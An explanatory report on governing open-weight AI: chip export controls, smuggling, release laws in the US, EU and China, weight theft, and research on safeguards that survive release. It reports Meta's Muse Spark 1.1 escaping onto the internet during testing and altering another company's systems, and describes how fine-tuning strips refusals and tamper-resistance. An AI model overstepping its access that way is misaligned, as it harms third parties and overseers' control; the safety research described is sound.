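US chip controls have changed direction several times. They originally applied to chips above certain performance limits, so Nvidia designed a slower chip for China, the H20. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States restricted it in April 2025. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited imports itself.

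In January 2026 the Trump administration allowed sales of the faster H200 to China, with 25% to be paid to the US government, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the United States, and require an independent laboratory to check every shipment. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling the H200 to China.

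Until late 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could still rent them in countries such as Malaysia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had advised that renting out compute was not an export because nothing was shipped to the customer. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives companies from China, Russia, Iran or other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of compute.

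The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, or a thirty-ninth of the example training run. The rule adds together data centres that share work, so a company can't legally combine 39 rentals of that size for one run. But the company might rent through subsidiaries in several countries, and each operator would see only its own part.

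Customer checks are supposed to prevent this. Chip exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre establishes who owns its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That gives Nvidia and the server makers a reason to investigate their customers. The rule also covers chips already installed in a data centre, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so an operator may need permission to take on a new Chinese client.

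The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, and BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. That support suggests BIS doubted it already had the authority.

The same rule formally ended the Biden-era control on exporting the weights of powerful closed models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United States had never enforced that control, and dropped it while tightening its control of chips.

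Congress may soon add more restrictions. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Its provisions on remote access could also settle the doubts about BIS's authority. The Match Act would press allies to limit sales of chipmaking machines to China, which still provides about 20% of ASML's revenue.

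The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location tracking or inventory monitoring. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip can't seem closer unless someone has copied the secret key that identifies it.

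Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but in late November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run Nvidia's location software. Tracking could reveal that a chip had moved or stopped responding, but not what it was computing. It would also do little about older chips already in China unless someone could add tracking to them.

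International proposals go further. Sastry and colleagues discuss a registry of AI chips and ways to monitor workloads without exposing private data. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes chips that produce verifiable records of training runs, and an international body similar to the IAEA to oversee the system. That body would need cooperation from China and the United States, as well as chips built to keep those records.

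### Smuggling and renting

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total compute. That would be enough for 22 of the example training runs at once, at 29,000 H100s each, if all the chips worked and were in the right places.

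Epoch combined two methods. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, then adjusted for false claims and undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell. The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000, which offers some reassurance that the total is roughly right. But the first relies heavily on a guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that only about a quarter of the diversion has been detected.

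Two alleged operations account for almost 90% of the documented total. US prosecutors say people linked to the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of equipment to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent much of it on to China. The accused allegedly used substitute servers and moved identification labels to mislead auditors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. In the other case, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The chips may not all have gone to China, and many of the allegations have yet to be tested in court.

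Trade records also point to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a higher estimate in November 2026 of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware. Tom's Hardware converts this to as many as 1.5 million recent chips, assuming that the figure covers the chips alone. The number of chips is lower if the figure includes the rest of the server and the cooling.

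Chinese companies could have obtained far more compute by renting than by smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s from 2022 through 2025, of which about 9 million were available to rent. The 9 million is an upper limit on what Chinese companies rented. The November rule may greatly reduce how much they can rent, but only if data centres can identify their real customers.

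### Getting more from fewer chips

A developer short of chips can copy some of another model's ability through distillation. It sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100,000 at Claude Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a 100-billion-parameter model on these answers takes 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. 32 chips could finish in about 26 hours.

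That is less than a ten-thousandth of the compute in the example training run, but it excludes the compute used to train the capable model that the developer needs to start with. The copy also learns only from the answers it is trained on. Chip controls can't stop distillation, so the company that serves the stronger model has to detect suspicious accounts and close them, which is difficult because a competitor can look like a customer with a million legitimate questions.

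Decentralised training spreads a training run across smaller groups of chips in different places. The main obstacle is communication, because the groups must repeatedly combine their updates to the model. For a 100-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, each exchange requires sending 200 gigabytes, which takes 27 minutes at one gigabit per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds, exchanging data after every step would be impractical. Exchanging data only every 500 steps adds about a third to the training time, though the model may learn less from each step.

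In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on chips spread across three continents. The training took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ in the example. Decentralised training at the frontier would be much harder, but it would weaken any system that relies on finding one enormous data centre. It would not reduce the number of chips needed, so controls on chip sales would still matter.

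A developer can also use more compute when the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. If a cheap model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro had an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt at a hacking task, it would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 70 attempts. In practice, a model may keep making the same mistake, and repetition helps most when success is easy to recognise. A threshold based on training compute misses these gains, but controls on chips limit them because every attempt uses a chip.

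### Do chip controls still slow China down?

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that more compute generally produces a more powerful model, and that China cannot make enough chips to overtake American developers without buying American chips. He thinks distillation lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the leading American models but not match or pass them. He therefore wants to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling and large-scale distillation.

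Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government could gain a lasting military advantage, which it could do without publishing a model. He sees a lower risk of cyber or biological attacks as an indirect benefit of slowing developers outside the reach of US law. Anthropic competes with those developers, and Amodei gives no measurements of how much distillation has helped them.

Epoch's figures give his argument some support. They imply that China had less than a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, even counting smuggled chips, although this excludes compute it rented abroad. Smuggled chips can also sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price, which buyers would not pay if they could easily get enough chips legally.

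Chinese manufacturers have struggled to fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* noted that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but that many were defective and developers had to share the supply. Limits on chipmaking equipment make it harder to expand production. This evidence is more than a year old, and China has had time to improve.

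Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, reach the opposite conclusion. They note that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and suggest that the shortage pushed Chinese developers to find cheaper methods and publish their models. They also note that Beijing discouraged its own developers from buying the H200, although it was better than the domestic alternatives. They take this as a sign that China is not putting the race for the best model above every other goal. It could equally mean that China would accept weaker chips for a few years to become independent of American ones.

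The narrowing gap shows that the controls were not enough to preserve a large American lead. It does not prove that they failed, because nobody knows how quickly Chinese developers would have advanced with unlimited chips. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that controls can gain time and raise a rival's costs but can no longer determine who leads.

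Any effect also takes years to appear. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented chip clusters in December 2025 mainly used Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Developers have kept training leading models with older chips for roughly four years. Chips smuggled in 2025 could therefore still be useful in 2029, regardless of what Congress passes now.

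### Models that already exist

Chip controls do nothing about weights already released. Anyone with a copy of Kimi K3 can fine-tune it using too little compute to reach any training threshold. Some specialised models, such as those trained on biological data, may also be dangerous despite needing far less compute than a general-purpose model.

For open-weight models, the controls can at most delay a developer from training and publishing something more dangerous. They also depend on where a company is based, not on whether it publishes its weights. A Chinese company that keeps its weights private faces the same restrictions as one that publishes them, while an American company with 29,000 chips can train a model and post the weights without breaking any chip control.

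## Can the law decide what developers release?

Limits on chips can delay a model, but once a company has trained one, it decides whether to publish the weights. A law can try to control that decision because few companies can make it, and a company that can afford to train a leading model has offices, bank accounts and employees that a government can find. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models in June 2026, the company complied the same evening.

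### Which developers a government can reach

Developers obey a government that can prosecute their managers and take their money. The US government has that power over Anthropic, as the Chinese government does over Moonshot. But the US government has little power over Moonshot, which can publish a model from Beijing even if American law prohibits it.

A country has leverage over a foreign company that wants customers there. The EU AI Act uses this leverage by requiring foreign developers of the most capable models to appoint a representative in the Union. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that the United States make compliance with its safety rules a condition of access to the American market. This works best against companies that sell a service, because a company that gives its weights away needs no American customers. However,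 *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Moonshot and Alibaba now ask outside companies that host their models for a share of the revenue.

A developer might also move abroad to escape a rule. The weights can be sent abroad in hours, but staff and chips take longer to move, and the home government may act before the move is complete. China already makes companies register any change of ownership or control that would put certain AI technologies in foreign hands.

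Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories, so Beijing has more influence than Washington or Brussels over what gets published. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop these releases. He concludes that its officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

### From a shutdown duty to disclosure

California came close to enacting a law that could have stopped a release when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have forbidden developers to make one available if that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued to enforce it.

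The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Companies that publish weights objected that they could not switch off other people's copies, and the bill's sponsor narrowed the duty to copies the developer controlled.

Responsibility for modified copies remained in dispute. Under the final text, someone who fine-tuned a model became responsible for the result only after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause critical harm. The distillation example in the previous section would use about 1/25,000 of that computing threshold, so nearly every modified copy would have remained the original developer's responsibility. Supporters thought this was fair because the developer chose to publish the model, while opponents said no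 careful company would publish on those terms.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The state laws that followed require much less.

| Law | Main duties | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Safeguards, testing, ability to shut down | Yes, through a court |
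| SB 53, California | Published safety plan, reports on new models and incidents | No |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | Outside audits | Apparently not |
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, security | Yes, by order of the European Commission |

Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must write, publish and follow a safety plan. If a company's plan rules out publishing a dangerous model, publishing one would break the law, but the company could write a weaker plan. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year.

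New York's legislature went further in 2025 and passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois's SB 315 appears to rely mainly on outside audits. An auditor can reveal that a company ignored its own safety plan, but that is different from having the power to block a release.

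Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For the same company, with turnover of $65 billion, the maximum fine would be almost $2 billion. The Commission could shut a Chinese model out of the European market, but it could not stop the developer from posting the weights in China.

### Washington's voluntary review

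The United States has no federal law on releasing models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked major developers to submit new models for government review 30 days before public release, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports.

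Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the review applies to served models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Developers may skip it, but industry executives told him that would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem. In June, the government had already acted against a model it disliked.

Both American and Chinese open-weight models are reportedly exempt from US tests. Officials told American developers about the Chinese exemption at a closed meeting on 4 August, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The Standard suggests that the government wanted to help American companies compete with China. MacCarthy credits a campaign by Nvidia and start-ups that aimed to prevent a ban on open models and also spared them from review.

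The exemption covers the wrong models. Officials test served models before launch, even though developers can repair or withdraw them afterward, but do not test models released as weights, which nobody can take back. A company could avoid the review by publishing its weights.

MacCarthy gives Meta as an example. During testing, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after opening the model to customers. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less rigorously.

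### Testing open and closed models alike

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, in the July statement the company published. Testers would look for cyber and biological dangers and for signs that a model might act against its developer's intentions. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. Amodei opposes banning open-weight models as a category. He argues that keeping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

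MacCarthy wants such a programme to be permanent and to include a ban on models that fail. The most common objection is that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is weak because a company that serves a model can notice the attempt and close the account. It would be better to test the open model with its safeguards removed. American government testers already remove the outer safeguards of served models before testing them.

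Even a good test can miss a flaw. Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards for every customer at once, but nobody can repair every copy of an open model after its release. Both kinds of model could therefore take the same test, with open models needing to pass by a wider safety margin.

Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, objects to regulation in general. He said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and "would be obsolete 48 hours after" officials had finished it, The Straits Times reports. The criticism about obsolescence is fair for fixed thresholds, but less so for tests that officials can update for each new model. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, by contrast, said on LinkedIn that the country still lacks a predictable process set by statute, and that a voluntary process for closed models concentrates the uncertainty on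 a handful of companies.

Amodei himself says the largest difficulty is that testing would have to be global and so include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it would serve China too. The United States and China were due to hold their first dialogue on AI safety in November, but days earlier the United States announced its limits on renting chips. Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

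### China's draft rules

Chinese officials were already considering their own limits. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* recounts a July Reuters report that the Ministry of Commerce had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of controlled exports.

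The draft would ban six of the AI technologies from export and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm JT&N. The banned technologies include AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to escape detection, if the AI passes set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Xie and Huang (2026), reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, quote a ministry spokesperson who warned that such tools could cause harm if "non-state actors" obtained them. AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence, presumably because defenders use it too.

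For large models, the licence requirement covers the weights, source code and architecture. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists three conditions, any one of which is enough:

1. The developer trained the model with at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the global top 10 in certain capabilities at the time of export.

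Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the parameter threshold but might not meet the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Moonshot can reportedly use about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba. At the H100 speed assumed in the previous section, those chips would need about 145 days to perform that many operations. A developer could also stay below both thresholds by building a smaller model with better methods.

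The ranking is harder to avoid, and it does not go out of date as a compute threshold does, because it changes as the leading models do. But a model's rank does not measure its danger. If ten better models appeared the week before a release, the same model might no longer need a licence. A company would also find it hard to predict whether its next model would need one.

Under a separate test, models trained on what China classes as "core data" could not leave the country, and those trained on "important data" would need a licence. JT&N notes an exception for models whose training data contains no more than 0.1% important data, provided the developer meets other safety conditions. These rules can apply even if the data never leaves China.

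What happens to a restricted model depends on how foreigners get it.

| Route to a foreign user | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Requests through an API, website or app | Exempt |
| A small version that runs on the user's device | Exempt |
| Copy on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Publication of the weights for everyone | Licence, which may be automatic |
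| Delivery of the weights to one foreign customer | Licence |
| Weights that are already public | Exempt |

A Chinese company could thus face closer scrutiny when it sells weights to one foreign bank than when it gives them to the whole world. American export law has a similar quirk. The Chinese ministry wants to support open-source development and promises approval more or less on filing. But Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the *South China Morning Post* that the practical meaning of this process remained unclear. Officials would learn of a release even if approval were automatic, and the fast track covers only technologies that need a licence, not those the draft would ban.

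One part of the package has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register exports of any listed technology, including exports already under way at that date. Akin says it is still unclear which activities they must register. The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, defended the plan and repeated the promise of quick approval for open-source releases. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal.

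### Controlling the file or the service

China's draft is almost the reverse of the American order of June. Under the draft, foreigners could use a leading Chinese model over the internet, but the developer would need a licence to give them the weights. The American order barred foreigners from using two models over the internet, while US export rules let anyone abroad download a published American model.

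China's approach fits the risks of release better, because the developer keeps control of the model and still earns money from foreign customers. However, those customers depend on a Chinese company, and some of them may collect the model's answers to train a copy. An order against a service takes effect faster and stops misuse through that service, but it also cuts off harmless users. Neither government has used its approach against the publication of leading models, which would be the hardest release to undo. China's draft would probably allow most of them to be published, and the United States does not restrict their publication.

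### What developers did without a ban

Some Chinese developers became more careful before any ban existed. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. They also reported that the newest models from all three companies had become better at defence.

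The draft gave the companies a reason to do this, since an open model that could attack critical infrastructure might fall under the ban. But they may have had other reasons. In October, researchers said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and developers would want to avoid being named in a similar report. The timing also makes the draft's influence uncertain. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) dates the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro to October, the same month as the draft. If that is right, Moonshot had probably decided to limit the model earlier, perhaps after the ministry's meetings that summer.

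Alibaba also has a commercial motive for withholding weights, because it runs a large cloud business and earns more when customers use Qwen on its servers. Webster thinks this is the most likely reason it withheld the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model earlier in the year. It resumed publishing the weights of its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8. A company that withholds a model by choice can change its mind within months, or a rival can publish an equally capable one.

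Weakening a model before release avoids part of this problem because every copy starts out weaker. Moonshot did this without giving up general ability, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the highest-scoring open-weight model in early December. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, says removing attack material from the training data is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect".

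### When someone takes the weights

Weights stay private only as long as the developer can protect them. LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta offered it to approved researchers in February 2023. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but other copies kept spreading. The largest version took up 130 gigabytes. Hobbyists compressed the smallest to about 4 gigabytes and soon had it running on laptops. Meta published the next version, Llama 2, openly that July. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral also leaked, which Mistral blamed on an employee of a customer with early access.

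Meta and Mistral had already given the weights to outsiders before the leaks, so no one had to break into the developers' servers. Sharing weights with selected partners therefore carries a risk that running the model only on the developer's servers does not, and each new recipient adds to it. Proposals to give researchers controlled access to weights also carry this risk, even though such access makes a ban easier to defend in court.

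RAND, an American research institute, counted 38 ways to steal weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), including bribery and attacks on suppliers. It recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter security for its most capable models, including a requirement that a second person approve access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

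The speed limit relies on the file's size. At 10 megabits per second, copying Kimi K3 would take 13 days instead of about three hours, so a thief would have to stay hidden for almost two weeks. Customers may barely notice the limit because a typical answer is only a few kilobytes. The limit offers less protection against an insider with access to the disks, and RAND judged that stopping the most capable states would take years of further investment.

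Like the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 addresses the risk that unreleased weights will be stolen. It makes large developers publish how they secure those weights. A foreign intelligence agency that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, and the developer may never find out. A criminal or a disgruntled employee might instead post the weights online for anyone to download.

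## Can safeguards be built into weights so that they last after release?

Once someone else holds a copy of a model, the only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights. If those safeguards last, a law could let companies publish capable models only if they include them, and officials could test for them before release. Otherwise, the only effective rule for a dangerous model is to require its developer to withhold the weights.

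### Why ordinary safeguards fail

People who run a model on their own machines can leave out the filters that companies use to check requests and answers, even if the developer publishes those filters with the weights.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that likens such training to a wrapper around the model's underlying abilities. Further training can therefore undo the refusals, even by accident when a company adapts a model to its own harmless documents. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the damage.

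In practice, people quickly remove refusals from released models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models without their guardrails, including hundreds of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to undo. Some simulate attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. Others use circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text.

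Researchers often measure a safeguard's resistance to further training in steps, each of which adjusts the weights after a small batch of examples. Developers of safeguards often report that their models withstand thousands of examples or more. But when other teams attacked the models, even the best methods lasted only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that survived several rounds of further training tended to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing it burdensome.

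### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to keep a model from learning dangerous biology in the first place. They filtered its training documents in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for technical terms linked to biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look.
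2. A small AI classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged too close to the dangerous topics.

The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the first stage had flagged, about 8% of the main training documents. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, with and without filtering, and tested them on harmless facts that people working on biological weapons would also need. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score 25%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also ran a version that did not show the choices together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss in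 unrelated subjects.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not raise their scores, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking. Planting false information about biological threats brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

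These results come from small models that were not competitive even with others of their size, and they concern only factual knowledge. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer, perhaps because a model can be abusive without knowing precise facts.

### Putting risky knowledge in removable parts

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model for them and another for everyone else, but would have to pay for two training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a way to get several versions from one run.

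A method called GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the model for each risky topic. When the model trains on a virology paper, for example, the virology modules always learn from it, but the general part learns from it only some of the time. Much of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the modules. The developer could delete them before publishing the weights and still serve the complete model to an approved laboratory. It would have to guard the modules closely, because if a thief published them, anyone with a public copy could restore the missing knowledge.

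In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They scored how well it predicted text on each topic against an ordinary model. A score of 1 means it did as well as the ordinary model at the end of training, and 0.5 means it did as well as that model halfway through. With the modules removed, GRAM came close to matching filtered models on the risky topics and still scored near 1 on general text.

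GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training text had no topic labels, which is closer to real conditions. Its score on the removed topics was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering and an ideal of zero. The 0.60 probably overstates how much dangerous knowledge is left, because a model can predict much of a virology paper from general English.

In a mild test of whether the knowledge would come back, the researchers retrained each model on only about 0.5 million tokens, hundreds of times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect that retraining on more tokens would partly restore it.

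| Approach | Further training it withstood | Cost in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Training to resist tampering | Several hundred steps in outside tests | Often a loss of knowledge and fluency |
| Filtering the training data | 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | None that the tests detected |
| Removable modules (GRAM) | About 0.5 million tokens, with no longer test | Small |

Roland and colleagues also tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed topics. But they add that larger models still contained more knowledge of those topics in absolute terms, which is what matters for misuse. The researchers have not tested how GRAM works with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei cited the research as a possible way to make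 open models safer, but Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models and is not sure it ever will.

### How OpenAI tested the worst case

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who had at least $1 million of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods and never released the resulting models.

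Researchers eliminated nearly all of a model's refusals without reducing its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using expert data and a web browser. The original model scored zero on written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The retrained model beat the human expert baseline on those questions, but still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

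The retrained model scored below o3, which OpenAI offers as a service, on all but one of the company's biology tests. It usually scored highest among the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level for biology, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach the "High" level in biology or hacking.

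Further training on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions barely raised the model's score on professional-level puzzles. Neither the model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

The researchers also found that filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, unlike in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss knew about as much biology as a similar model trained without that reduction. The remaining text may have been enough to learn from. A law that required companies to filter training data but not to test the result could therefore achieve very little.

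Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better, for instance with more data or better tools. They also warn against judging each release only by how much danger it adds to existing open models, because small increases could eventually add up to a dangerous level.

### What later evaluations found

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

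Outside researchers have begun to fill the gap. *TamperBench* (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with special defences. The aim was to make results comparable, since they had previously depended on each team's choice of attack. The US government's testing centre examined GLM-5.2 only after Z.ai had published it. Kimi K3 got about halfway through the British institute's simulated network attack. This suggests that the reassuring hacking results for gpt-oss are a poor guide to newer models, although OpenAI tested gpt-oss on different networks.

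### Missing knowledge and general skill

A model can use information it never learned if someone includes that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 biology questions along with passages that contained the answers, and the models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied text. Much of the improvement in OpenAI's biology tests also came from giving the model a web browser.

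O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model. This is only partly reassuring, because a model might explain a passage that the person could not understand. But Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that knows little biology may be worse at finding the right sources, as non-experts usually are, though they know of no direct test of this in large models.

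Hacking is harder to remove because it relies on the same skills as ordinary programming. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding how it works. GRAM's cybersecurity modules were trained on research papers, so deleting them would probably leave much of a model's programming skill in place. Most of the retrained gpt-oss's failures were general, such as mismanaging time or giving up on promising approaches too soon. A developer that fixes those weaknesses to improve an office assistant may also make the model better at hacking. The reduced hacking abilities of Tencent's and Moonshot's latest models may therefore be easy to restore.

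### Is it enough to make misuse more expensive?

O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the attack costs about $100. Kimi K3 has roughly 400 times as many parameters, so the same attack might cost around $40,000 if the price rose in proportion to size. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million, and nobody has shown that filtering would stop such an attacker.

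Teaching a model the material filtered from its training data can take expertise as well as computing power. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. Filtering may therefore work best against novices, the people OpenAI's "High" level mainly concerns. A trained virologist could more easily teach a model the missing material but also has less need of its help.

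A filtered model's protection could still fail for everyone if one expert restored the missing knowledge and published the modified weights. People have many times removed a model's refusals and published the result, in many cases perhaps because refusals also block harmless work. Fewer people have a reason to teach a model about dangerous pathogens, so a filtered model might stay safe for longer.

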